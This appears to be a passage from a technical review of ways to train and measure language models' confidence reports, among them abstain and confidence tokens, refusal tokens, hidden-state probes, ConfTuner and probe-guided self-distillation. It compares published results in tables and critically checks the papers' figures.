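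Most of this seemingly large improvement comes from the new method using the token less readily, and relatively little comes from better telling right answers from wrong ones. The published figures imply that R-Tuning marked about 90% of wrong answers and the new method about 56%. Treating the token as a two-level report gives an AUROC of about 0.70 for R-Tuning and 0.73 for the new method.

The same paper tests SEAL, a later method that, like Cohen and colleagues' method, moves part of the target to an abstain token at individual positions. On two datasets outside the training domain, SEAL was about four percentage points less accurate than the method that adds the token after the answer. This gap is partly due to the scoring, because the paper counts any SEAL response containing the token as incorrect but, for the other method, still counts a correct answer followed by an IDK token as correct.

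### Confidence tokens for routing

If a program reads the token's probability instead of waiting for the token to appear, its level of caution doesn't have to be fixed. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* with two new tokens, "confident" and "unconfident". They use them for routing, in which a small model answers the questions it can handle and passes the rest to a larger, more expensive one.

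The small model first answers the training questions. Chuang and colleagues add the confident token after each right answer and the unconfident token after each wrong one, then fine-tune with LoRA. Like Wang and colleagues, they exclude the text of the wrong answers from the loss. After training, the score for an answer is

confidence = P(confident) / (P(confident) + P(unconfident))

The score uses the yes-or-no formula, with two new tokens replacing "yes" and "no." Each new token's embedding starts as an average of existing embeddings. If both start from the same average, the score is exactly 0.5 for every answer before training, so any information in the score afterwards comes from fine-tuning.

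The program sends the answers with the lowest scores to the larger model. The table gives the share of questions that Llama 3 8B had to pass on for the whole system to match the accuracy of Llama 3 70B:

| Confidence score | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from a prompt | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| "Yes" and "no" probabilities from a prompt | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
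| Answer's token probability, after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Confidence tokens | **39%** | **49%** | **65%** | **40%** |

Confidence tokens did best on all four datasets, but the table doesn't show that tokens are a better format than numbers. The numeric confidence scores came from prompting alone, and the fine-tuned baseline wasn't trained on whether its answers were right. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same labels to write "yes" and "no", or 0 and 100.

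The calibration results are hard to interpret. On GSM8K, Chuang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.019 and a Brier score of 0.400. With ordinary ten-bin ECE, a value that low should come with a Brier score of about 0.3 at most, so the two figures can't both follow the standard definitions. This discrepancy doesn't affect the routing results, because routing uses only the order of the scores.

Transfer varied by model. When Chuang and colleagues trained on OpenbookQA and tested on MMLU, Mistral 7B had to pass on 75% of questions, only slightly more than the 70% it needed after training on MMLU itself. For Llama, the share rose from 39% to 70%, which erased most of the original saving but was still better than the other methods.

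The scores did carry over to a somewhat different task. Chuang and colleagues removed the correct option from half of the multiple-choice questions in a test set, so every available answer to those questions was wrong. The confidence tokens identified these questions better than any other score did, even though the training data contained no such questions.

### Refusal tokens with an adjustable threshold

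*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) puts the token at the start of the response. During training, every refusal begins with a "refuse" token and every other response with a "respond" token. The model learns to produce the appropriate token and then a response that matches it.

The developer can set the level of caution after training by choosing how probable the "refuse" token must be for the model to refuse. If the token has a probability of 0.3, the model refuses at a threshold of 0.1 and answers at 0.5. Jain and colleagues give the example of a question about when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, the model corrects the author to H. G. Wells, but with a high one it makes up a date. Without such a token, changing the refusal rate usually means retraining on a different mix of data.

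Only some of these refusals are self-assessments. The training data, CoCoNot, includes unsafe and incomplete requests as well as questions the model cannot answer. A high probability on the "refuse" token can therefore mean that the model shouldn't answer, whether or not it could.

Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with and without the tokens and scored its refusals by F1, which combines precision and recall. Including the tokens raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 before they adjusted any threshold. It also made the model more consistent across five attempts at the same request. The model refused all five times or answered all five times for 87% of requests, up from 81%.

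Jain and colleagues also trained a version with a separate refusal token for each of five categories. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for the two categories with the lowest refusal rates raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946 and refusals of harmless requests only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a single refusal token, the same threshold raised refusals of harmless requests from 13.3% to 22.8%. They chose the category thresholds using the test requests, so the small gain in F1 is probably slightly overstated.

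The token doesn't guarantee the matching behavior. After a "refuse" token, the model answered anyway in 29 of 1,048 cases. After a "respond" token, it refused in 46 of 323. A program that counts tokens would therefore miss some refusals. Some mismatches are reasonable responses, such as one in which the model says it has no personal opinion on climate change and then summarizes the science.

The training examples near the boundary between questions to refuse and questions to answer matter as much as the token. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. When the refusal training included no similar but answerable questions, the model also began refusing about 15% of ordinary TriviaQA questions, up from almost none. Adding one answerable question about dated events for each refusal prevented this.

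### A marker during reasoning

Guo and colleagues train Llama 3.1 8B to write their "uncertain" marker while it is still reasoning. They begin with supervised fine-tuning on examples that contain the marker and then switch to reinforcement learning. The reward has four levels:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0 |

A response that uses the marker more than twice also loses 0.5 points for each extra use, up to a total of 2 points.

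The marker costs 1.5 points if the answer is right and saves 2 points if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance η of being right, the marker pays off when

2(1 − η) > 1.5η

which means that η is below about 0.57. An ideal model would therefore use the marker whenever its chance of being right was under 57%. Unlike the threshold for a refusal token, this one is fixed by the reward, so changing it takes another training run.

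Changing the four reward values changed how often the model used the marker. An earlier version of the reward gave 5 points for a correct answer without the marker, 1 for a correct answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −1 for a wrong answer without it. With these values, using the marker raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 20%. The model trained with this reward marked 61% of its wrong answers and about 16% of its right ones. With the final reward, it marked 76% and about 36%. It marked more of its wrong answers mainly because it used the marker more often overall, and the gap between the two rates shrank from 45 to 40 percentage points.

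In one published example, the model is asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born. It correctly names Alice Paul, writes that it can't find her birthplace, and puts the marker there. It then gives the marker as its final answer, so a signal meant to accompany answers replaces one. In another example, the model is asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point. The correct answer is water polo, but the model answers "golf" in one short step with no marker, and a marker written during reasoning can't help much when there is hardly any reasoning.

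#### Coverage of wrong answers

Guo and colleagues use the marker to decide when to retrieve documents. When it appears, they use a probe on the model's hidden states to make the final decision. They report that the share of wrong answers sent to retrieval rose from 15.1% before training (128 of 848) to 88.2% after it (576 of 653).

Both figures should be treated with some caution. The 15.1% starting point may be unusually low, because the untrained model used the marker in only 133 responses in this test but marked 39% of its wrong answers in another test with the same number of questions. The trained model used the marker in 649 responses, 77% of which were wrong. That is about 499 marked wrong answers, fewer than the 576 that supposedly went to retrieval. The marker alone seems to cover about 76% of wrong answers, which matches the figure from the reward experiments.

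#### The marker against a number

Guo and colleagues also compared the marker with their trained numeric confidence as a trigger for retrieval. They used 500 questions from each of five datasets. The model answered once, retrieved documents if the trigger fired, and then answered again. Exact match is the share of final answers that match the answer key:

| Method | Exact match | Share of questions with retrieval |
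|---|---|---|
| Original model, no retrieval | 25.9% | 0% |
| Original model, always retrieves | 28.4% | 100% |
| Trained marker | 40.9% | 61.4% |
| Trained numeric confidence | 41.6% | 48.1% |

The number did slightly better with considerably less retrieval. The published averages over the five datasets are 41.6% for the number and 40.9% for the marker. The marker's average matches its individual scores, but the number's scores average 43.6%, so its lead may be larger than reported. Most of the difference comes from Natural Questions, where the number reached 52.4% and the marker 41.4%. The marker was ahead on TriviaQA (66.6% against 63.2%) and very slightly ahead on HotpotQA.

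Both kinds of training also improved the model's answers, so better timing of retrieval accounts for only part of the gain over the original model. But the triggers did need training. When Guo and colleagues only prompted the original model to use the marker, it triggered retrieval on 3.5% of questions and reached 20.5% exact match. When they prompted it for a number, it triggered retrieval on 13.1% and reached 21.8%.

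The two versions differed in more than output format, so the results don't show that numbers work better than special tokens. A proper scoring rule trained the number to match the chance of being right, while the marker's reward encouraged the model to flag anything below 57%, which by itself leads to more retrieval. The timing also differed, since the number came after the answer. The numeric results list Llama 3 as the starting model and the marker results list Llama 3.1, so the starting weights may also have differed. And because the marker is a string of existing tokens, the comparison doesn't involve a new vocabulary item.

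## Adding a separate head that predicts correctness

A separate head reports confidence without writing anything, so the developer doesn't have to choose words, digits or markers. The simplest kind is a linear probe. It takes a hidden state h from a frozen language model and computes

confidence = σ(w · h + b)

where w has one weight for each number in h, b is a constant and σ is again the sigmoid function.

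Training takes four steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions, and a grader marks each answer as correct (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0).
2. The experimenter runs each question and answer through the model and saves the hidden state from one layer at one position, such as the last token of the answer.
3. An optimizer adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(confidence) for a correct answer and −ln(1 − confidence) for a wrong one.
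4. The experimenter repeats this for several layers and keeps the one that works best on held-out questions.

If a hidden state has just two numbers, h = (2, −1), and the head has w = (0.5, 0.8) and b = −1, then w · h + b = 1 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.8, and the sigmoid gives a confidence of 0.31. If the answer is wrong, the optimizer subtracts a multiple of 0.31h from w and the same multiple of 0.31 from b. If the multiple is one half, w becomes (0.19, 0.955), b becomes −1.155, and the confidence drops to 0.15.

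Cross-entropy with 0-or-1 labels suits a probe, although it pushes written numbers to the extremes. Suppose a model gets 70% of a group of questions right, and its hidden states don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The loss is then lowest when the probe outputs 0.7, and the user gets exactly that value.

The last layer is often not the best one to use. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two reasoning models and got the best results about 60% to 65% of the way through the network. On unfamiliar datasets, the probes got worse toward the output.

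### Frozen and jointly trained heads

A probe can't change the model's answers, because the model computes them from its original weights without using w or b. A developer can therefore delete the probe or replace it with a better one without affecting the answers.

That is no longer true if the head and the model train together. The head's loss then also adjusts the weights that produce h, and the model uses those weights to choose its next token. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) gives an example from a different task, comparing the sizes of numbers. It trains a probe and LoRA adapters together with

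total loss = language-modeling loss + β × probe loss

The model's written comparisons were best when β was 0.02. A small contribution from the probe's loss apparently improved what the model wrote, but a head trained on correctness might not do the same.

Yax and colleagues use a separate adapted copy of the model to predict confidence. This leaves the original model's answers unchanged, but the system has to switch weights and process the text again.

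### The P(IK) head

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an early and influential head in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). It uses only the question to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before the model proposes one.

Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole language model along with the P(IK) head, as *Do Language Models know what they know?*, a post on the Nous Research forum, points out. P(IK) is therefore not a probe in the strict sense, although people often call it one.

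They also considered having the model write a percentage. They had hoped this would generalize better to new tasks, but early experiments showed no major gain, so they used the head.

P(IK) worked well on the kinds of questions it was trained on and partly generalized to other tasks, where its scores still tended to be higher for questions the model could answer but were poorly calibrated. The scores also rose, as they should, when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint for solving a math problem.

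### Frozen features, trained features and a worded question

Kapoor and colleagues come closest to testing a separate head against a report in words. They trained three versions on the same graded answers:

| Version | What they trained | Where the confidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A small neural network | The network's output, based on the frozen model's last layer |
| LoRA | The same kind of network, plus LoRA adapters in the model | The network's output, based on the adapted model's last layer |
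| LoRA + Prompt | LoRA adapters in the model | The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" when asked if the answer is correct |

Probe and LoRA use the same head, so comparing them shows how much adapting the model's hidden states helps. LoRA and LoRA + Prompt both adapt the model, so comparing them shows the effect of putting the task into words.

The training data was about 20,000 examples sampled from 16 datasets. The six models were LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and their chat versions. Kapoor and colleagues tested them on MMLU, both as a multiple-choice exam and with the options removed, so the models had to write their own answers. Before computing ECE, they applied temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant fitted on held-out data. This corrects general overconfidence but doesn't change the order of the scores.

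The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions but did clearly worse than LoRA + Prompt on open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that good performance depends on both adapting the features and using a worded question. They present the scores for the three versions as bar charts, and the scores vary widely between models, so it is hard to say how much each change contributes.

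About 1,000 graded examples were almost as useful as 20,000, so a shortage of training data probably doesn't explain the probe's poor result. The choice of layer might partly explain it, because Kapoor and colleagues used only the last one.

LoRA + Prompt, the worded version, differs from Probe and LoRA in more than its wording. Its output layer already represents each answer token, while the network in Probe and LoRA starts from scratch. The tokens were "i" for no and "ii" for yes, so the prompt had to supply their meaning. The question about correctness is also an instruction that the other versions lack. Although the prompt is in words, the model does not write out its confidence.

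#### New subjects and answer types

The training data contained almost no social science questions, yet LoRA + Prompt did about as well on social science as on other subjects. It also gave lower confidence to unanswerable questions than the untrained yes-or-no method did.

Changing the type of answer was harder. Kapoor and colleagues trained versions on multiple-choice questions and tested them on open-ended ones, then did the reverse. Going from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was the more difficult direction. The probe didn't generalize well there, but LoRA + Prompt did, and even when trained only on multiple-choice questions, it beat a probe trained on open-ended ones.

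They also tested LoRA + Prompt on 62 easy programming problems, although the training data contained no code. These are the scores for the yes-or-no probabilities before and after training:

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 0.569 → 0.800 | 0.410 → 0.464 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.662 → 0.851 | 0.702 → 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.471 → 0.702 | 0.527 → 0.561 |

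Discrimination improved in all three models, but calibration improved in only one. The LLaMA result is very weak evidence because only two of the 62 problems (3.2%) were solved. The test also didn't include the probe or the LoRA head, so it can't show whether the worded question helped.

The probe is weak on open-ended questions, so it is unclear how much it gets from the model's internal state. A classifier that uses general-purpose sentence embeddings, which another model computes from the text alone, did about as well.

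### Number tokens against a classifier

Li and colleagues compare ConfTuner with a separate classifier on Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier has the same shape as the model's output layer and takes the final hidden state as input, while the rest of the model stays frozen. One version starts with random weights, and another with a copy of the model's embedding matrix, which Li and colleagues describe as shared with its output layer. The second version should therefore begin by reproducing the probabilities the model already gives to each number.

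| Version | HotpotQA (as in training), AUROC | HotpotQA, ECE | Four unseen datasets, AUROC | Four unseen datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted number, no training | 0.688 | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.226 |
| Frozen model, random classifier | 0.682 | 0.087 | 0.596 | 0.228 |
| Frozen model, classifier copied from the model | 0.736 | 0.058 | 0.636 | 0.149 |
| ConfTuner | 0.738 | 0.041 | 0.658 | 0.125 |

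Li and colleagues report that ConfTuner averaged an AUROC of 0.674 and an ECE of 0.108 over all five datasets. The copied classifier averaged 0.656 and 0.131, and the random classifier averaged 0.634 and 0.200. However, the random classifier's individual AUROC scores average 0.613, so the reported 0.634 is probably an error.

The random classifier learned to lower its confidence on HotpotQA, but this didn't transfer. On the unseen datasets, its ECE was no better than that of the untrained model's written percentages.

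Starting the classifier from the model's own matrix closed about 70% of the AUROC gap and 75% of the ECE gap between the random classifier and ConfTuner. The copied classifier had a slightly higher AUROC than ConfTuner on TriviaQA (0.687 against 0.682). ConfTuner led most clearly on GSM8K's mathematics questions (0.701 against 0.652).

This suggests that a large part of ConfTuner's advantage over a new head comes from its initial weights. The model's output layer already has a row for each number, and pretraining has probably given similar numbers similar rows. A classifier that starts with random rows has to learn what each of its 101 outputs stands for.

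The comparison doesn't show that text is a better format than a head, because ConfTuner also adapts the model and the classifiers don't. Any difference could come from the trained features instead of the format. ConfTuner also trains more weights, about 3.4 million in its adapters, compared with about 414,000 in the rows for the numbers 0 to 100. Those rows still have a hundred times as many weights as a linear probe. A probe with a single output wouldn't have to learn 101 rows, so it might have done much better than the random classifier. The comparison lacks a test of the same classifier with LoRA adapters in the model.

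### Probes against prompted reports

Several papers from 2026 found the opposite, with probes beating written confidence by a wide margin. In most of these comparisons, the written reports came from prompting, while the probe was trained on thousands of graded answers.

Xi and colleagues fitted a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and applied it just before the model's final answer, after its reasoning. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

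| Test set | Accuracy | Prompted number, ECE | Probe, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (as in the probe's training) | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe also had a higher AUROC on every dataset, for both Qwen and a second model, Ministral 3 8B. On EntityQuestions, for example, Qwen's AUROC was 0.913 with the probe and 0.812 with the prompted number. A probe always returns a value, while Qwen gave no usable number in 28% of its NQ-open responses.

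To see how much of this comes from the labels alone, Xi and colleagues corrected the prompted numbers with isotonic regression on TriviaQA. This reduced ECE on that dataset to 0.013, slightly better than the probe. On the other three datasets, the corrected numbers had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. A simple correction is therefore enough for questions like those in TriviaQA, but the probe's calibration transfers much better to other datasets.

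Xi and colleagues also trained ConfTuner on the same model, which allows a rare comparison between a probe and a trained written report. The probe was still better calibrated than ConfTuner, which had an ECE of 0.048 on TriviaQA and 0.125 on the other datasets. This seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, whose frozen classifiers did worse than ConfTuner. But those classifiers used the last layer and had a separate output for each number, while Xi and colleagues chose the best layer and needed only one output. The ConfTuner result also comes from a single run. A weak probe may therefore reflect poor design choices more than a limit of the format.

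#### Where the advantage shrinks

The probe's advantage also depends on the language model. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate their chance of success before answering. They scored the estimates by the average squared difference between each estimate and the share of 100 sampled answers that were correct. This is a Brier score without the part that comes from chance variation in the answers, so lower is better.

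The probe beat the prompted reports on all seven datasets for Olmo 3 7B and on five for Qwen3 8B. For gpt-oss-20b, a prompted number did best on all seven, but on most of them only after isotonic regression. On TriviaQA, Olmo scored 0.272 with a prompted number, 0.184 after isotonic regression and 0.110 with the probe (lower is better). The corresponding scores for gpt-oss-20b were 0.120, 0.081 and 0.103.

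Cost still favors the probe. It needs less computation than generating one token, while a prompted report requires the model to write a response.

How much a probe helps also depends on the subject. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compares the two methods on five open models after they have answered. The probes lowered ECE by 0.17 on factual questions and 0.18 on logic questions, but only 0.06 on mathematics. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for written probabilities in a forecasting experiment. The written probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5, but forecasts stated at 0.93 were right only 70% of the time.

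Even a good probe may rely on fairly obvious clues. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a head, a small transformer rather than a linear probe, on reasoning about hard mathematics problems. It reached an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

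That head also missed some kinds of error far more often than others. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave a confidence of at least 0.5 to 81% of the wrong answers in which one step had ruined an otherwise recoverable solution. It did the same for 47% of the wrong answers in which another attempt could still have succeeded from every point tested.

Prompted confidence numbers may predict correctness poorly because they measure the model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer, state their confidence and then decide whether to give the answer to a user. Stated confidence was more closely related to this decision than to correctness. If this explains the poor predictions, rescaling the numbers can't supply the missing information about correctness.

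### Training the model to write the probe's number

A probe doesn't help someone who sees only the model's text. One solution is to score the model's answers with the probe, then train the model to write those scores as its confidence. Only the probe's training requires graded answers.

Cacioli does this with LoRA in *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), which covers eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the models' written confidence averaged about 95% to 99%, while probes on seven of the eight had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88. After training, the written reports of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. Above 100%, the report separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probe used to train it.

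At the larger scale of 70 billion parameters, training in two stages closed 66% of the gap, but only when Cacioli used the probabilities behind the confidence tokens instead of the number the model wrote. A user who sees only text wouldn't get that benefit. Cacioli also applied a further correction to the scores before computing the reported ECE of 0.042.

#### Rewriting the model's own responses

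Xi and colleagues use a similar method, probe-guided self-distillation, for reasoning models. The model answers each training question 20 times, and the probe scores each response. A program then replaces every confidence the model stated, including any in its reasoning, with the probe's score. In one example, the model wrongly names York as the first British European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) with a confidence of 85. The probe scores the response 0.665, so the program changes both mentions of 85 to 66.

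The new number may contradict the surrounding text, for example if the model has written "definitely true" and the probe gives 35%. Another language model therefore checks that the tone matches the number, and the program keeps only responses that pass. Xi and colleagues then fine-tune the model's base version, which has had no instruction or reasoning training, on 10,000 of these responses.

They also trained versions with other confidence targets. All the scores below are for numbers written by Qwen3-14B:

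| Training | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | Three unseen datasets, ECE | Three unseen datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The model's original numbers | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Share of its sampled answers that were correct | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe's score for the response | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe's average score for the question | **0.012** | **0.930** | **0.099** | 0.785 |
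| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | **0.815** |

Training on the original numbers made little difference, so the gain came from the new targets and not from extra practice at writing confidence. The written reports didn't quite match the probe on unseen factual questions, where the probe's average ECE was 0.056. But in a separate experiment on multiple-choice questions, after training on MMLU, the written reports had a lower ECE than the probe on the harder MMLU-Pro (0.058 versus 0.089).

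The probe's scores made better targets than the measured success rates, even though the success rates were closer to the true accuracy on the training questions. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on the model's hidden state. A measured success rate also reflects things that the hidden state doesn't encode, which the model can only memorize.

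Averaging the probe's scores for each question worked at least as well as using its score for each response, because the probe mostly distinguishes between questions. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen.

ConfTuner, which is trained on graded answers without a probe, is the strongest competing method in the table. Some of its disadvantage in ECE may come from starting with the instruction-tuned model instead of the base one. When Xi and colleagues started their own method from the instruction-tuned model, using the probe's score for each response, ECE on the unseen datasets was 0.135 and AUROC was 0.774. Both are worse than ConfTuner's 0.125 and 0.815, although the ECE difference is small enough to be noise. Training on a probe's scores is therefore not clearly better than training on graded answers with a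 suitable loss.

Probe-guided training kept the model's confidence statements consistent within a response. About 22% of ConfTuner's responses gave a confidence during the reasoning as well as at the end, and in 28% of those the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. With probe-guided training, this happened in 0.1% of such responses.

A model that learns from a probe can also learn the probe's mistakes. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe's confidence still averaged 0.67, and the trained model's written confidence was also high.

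#### Alternatives to a written report

A developer can also adjust a model's written confidence score without retraining the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a vector to the model's hidden states as it runs, to move the stated confidence up or down, closer to the model's internal estimate of its accuracy. This still requires access to the hidden states every time the model answers.

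*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* sounds as if it also teaches a model to write its confidence, but its final report is still the output of a separate head. A probe on the hidden states after the answer produces a score t. A second linear predictor uses the hidden states from before the answer and learns to output c, with the loss

Σ (c − t)²

On factual questions, this second predictor reached an AUROC of 0.731. A probe trained directly on correctness from the same early states reached 0.696, and the teacher, which had access to the answer, reached 0.756. The method therefore achieves over half of the improvement gained by waiting for the answer, with less than half the compute. It transferred to new datasets in the same domain but did much worse across domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

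The paper also calls the method very data-efficient, because 25 examples were enough to beat an early probe trained on 25 graded answers. That comparison is uneven, since the teacher had already learned from the full set of graded answers.

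## Testing whether the report transfers to new phrasings, formats and tasks

Users and programs may ask for a model's confidence in different words than its developers used during training, request a different kind of report, or ask about an unfamiliar subject. The best evidence is on the switch from numbers to words, and it comes mainly from ConfTuner.

### From numbers to words

Li and colleagues trained their ConfTuner models only on numerical confidence and then asked them for "low", "medium" or "high" confidence. For Llama, average AUROC over the five datasets rose by 0.082 with numbers and by 0.079 with words. Dividing the second gain by the first gives a rough measure of how much carried over, in this case 97%.

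| Model | AUROC with numbers | AUROC with words | Share of gain, all five datasets | Share of gain, four unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.592 → 0.674 | 0.572 → 0.651 | 97% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.616 → 0.686 | 0.552 → 0.629 | 109% | 74% |
| Ministral | 0.522 → 0.681 | 0.519 → 0.664 | 91% | 93% |

Qwen's 109% means that its reports in words improved more than its reports in numbers. Without HotpotQA, the training dataset, the shares for Llama and Qwen fall to about three quarters (last column). Before training, both models ranked their HotpotQA answers fairly well with numbers (0.688 and 0.686) but much less well with words (0.586 and 0.566), so the reports in words had more room to improve. The average over all five datasets therefore overstates how complete the transfer is on new questions.

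Some individual results were poor. Qwen's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.766 with numbers and 0.596 with words. Ministral's score with words on StrategyQA fell from 0.535 to exactly 0.500, perhaps because it labeled every answer with the same word.

Li and colleagues didn't train a version on words, so it's unclear whether such a version would have done better on this test, and transfer from words to numbers is untested. Some of the gap between the two formats probably comes from ties, which are more common with three words.

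Other training methods transferred less well. LACIE rewards a model for sounding confident when it is right and unconfident when it is wrong. Li and colleagues trained models with this method on HotpotQA. The training raised Llama's average AUROC from 0.592 to 0.623 when the model expressed its confidence in numbers, but lowered AUROC from 0.572 to 0.513 when the model used words. Qwen's AUROC rose by 0.030 with numbers and fell by 0.022 with words.

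Llama's worst result with LACIE was 0.394 on GSM8K, meaning its wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than its right ones. Its accuracy on GSM8K also seems to have fallen from 79.4% before training to 34.5% in this test, although the paper labels these figures inconsistently. If so, the new prompt disrupted much more than LACIE's choice of confidence words.

#### Help from the test prompt

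The prompt for the word test gave Llama a rule for converting percentages into words. It defined "high" as 66% to 100%, "medium" as 33% to 66% and "low" as 0% to 33%, so a model that would have written "80%" only had to find the range containing 80. The prompt also included three worked examples, with the same questions and answers as in the training prompt. Their confidence values were 90%, 100% and 0% in training, and "high", "high" and "low" in the test.

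The instructions can't explain the whole gain, because the untrained models presumably received them too and still scored only 0.52 to 0.57. Qwen and Ministral had also trained on a scale of 0 to 9, so the percentages in the test prompt didn't match the numbers they had learned to write. Training seems to have improved how the models ranked their answers, and the prompt then specified which words to use. A harder test would leave out the ranges and examples, or reverse the scale so that "low" means a low risk of error.

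Li and colleagues also tried a looser prompt that asked Llama to express its uncertainty while answering. GPT-4o then read each response and estimated the confidence it implied, from 0% to 100%. Average AUROC rose from 0.624 before training to 0.682 after, an increase 71% as large as the one with numeric confidence reports. Half of this improvement came from GSM8K, where AUROC rose from 0.542 to 0.687.

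Calibration carried over less well. ECE fell from 0.191 to 0.148, about a quarter of the improvement with numerical reports, and on StrategyQA it rose from 0.110 to 0.172. These scores depend on how GPT-4o interprets phrases such as "fairly certain". GPT-4o might also assign lower confidence to an answer it can identify as wrong, which would raise AUROC before and after training.

There is no comparable test for special tokens or separate heads. Cohen and colleagues saw their IDK-trained model abstain in ordinary words, but without a baseline this is only weak evidence about transfer. A separate head can't answer in another format because it always outputs a single value.

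### Rating an answer or choosing between questions

Changing the vocabulary leaves the underlying judgment the same, since the model still has to decide how likely its answer is to be right. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, changed the judgment itself. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two tasks, separately and together:

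- **Rating:** the model answers one question and gives its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.
- **Choice:** the model sees two questions, picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly, and then answers both.

The labels for both tasks come from the same samples. The model answers each training question ten times, and the agreement score is the share of answers that match the most common one. In the choice task, the correct answer is the question with the higher agreement score. In the rating task, the target is the measured accuracy of all questions with the same agreement score. For example, eight matching answers out of ten might give a target of only 0.35 on MMLU-Pro. Steyvers and colleagues add random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction to the target so that the model doesn't memorize a few values.

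If accuracy rises with agreement, the two sets of labels rank the questions in the same order. A model that learned to rate its answers perfectly would therefore have enough information to choose between two questions.

The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. Steyvers and colleagues tested the models on new questions from these datasets and on three unseen ones: TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA (medical questions) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). These are the AUROC scores for ratings on the unseen datasets:

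| Model and test set | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on choices | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | **0.76** |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | **0.79** |
| GPT-4.1-mini, LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | **0.66** |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TruthfulQA | 0.66 | **0.67** | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MetaMedQA | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.58 | **0.75** |
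| Llama 3.1 70B, LegalBench | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | **0.71** |

Training on choices hardly improved the calibration of the models' ratings, which isn't surprising because it gave them no practice at writing numbers. GPT's ECE on LegalBench fell from 0.33 to 0.27, but its accuracy also rose from 58% to 66%, which makes a model less overconfident even if its reports stay the same.

Training on ratings improved calibration in medicine and law. On MetaMedQA, ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18 for GPT and from 0.27 to 0.09 for Llama. On TruthfulQA, ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for GPT and from 0.08 to 0.18 for Llama, but Steyvers and colleagues don't mark either increase as statistically significant. If the increases are real, they might be because the training questions were harder, since Steyvers and colleagues had removed some of the questions with perfect agreement. GPT got only 21% to 49% of the test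 questions from its training datasets right, compared with 81% on TruthfulQA, so it may have learned to be too cautious for easy questions.

For the choice task, the next table gives the share of pairs in which the model picked the question it answered correctly. It includes only pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Model and test set | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on choices | Trained on both |
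|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, TruthfulQA | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.56 | **0.58** |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MetaMedQA | 0.66 | 0.74 | **0.80** | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, LegalBench | 0.70 | **0.74** | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TruthfulQA | 0.62 | 0.58 | **0.64** | 0.61 |
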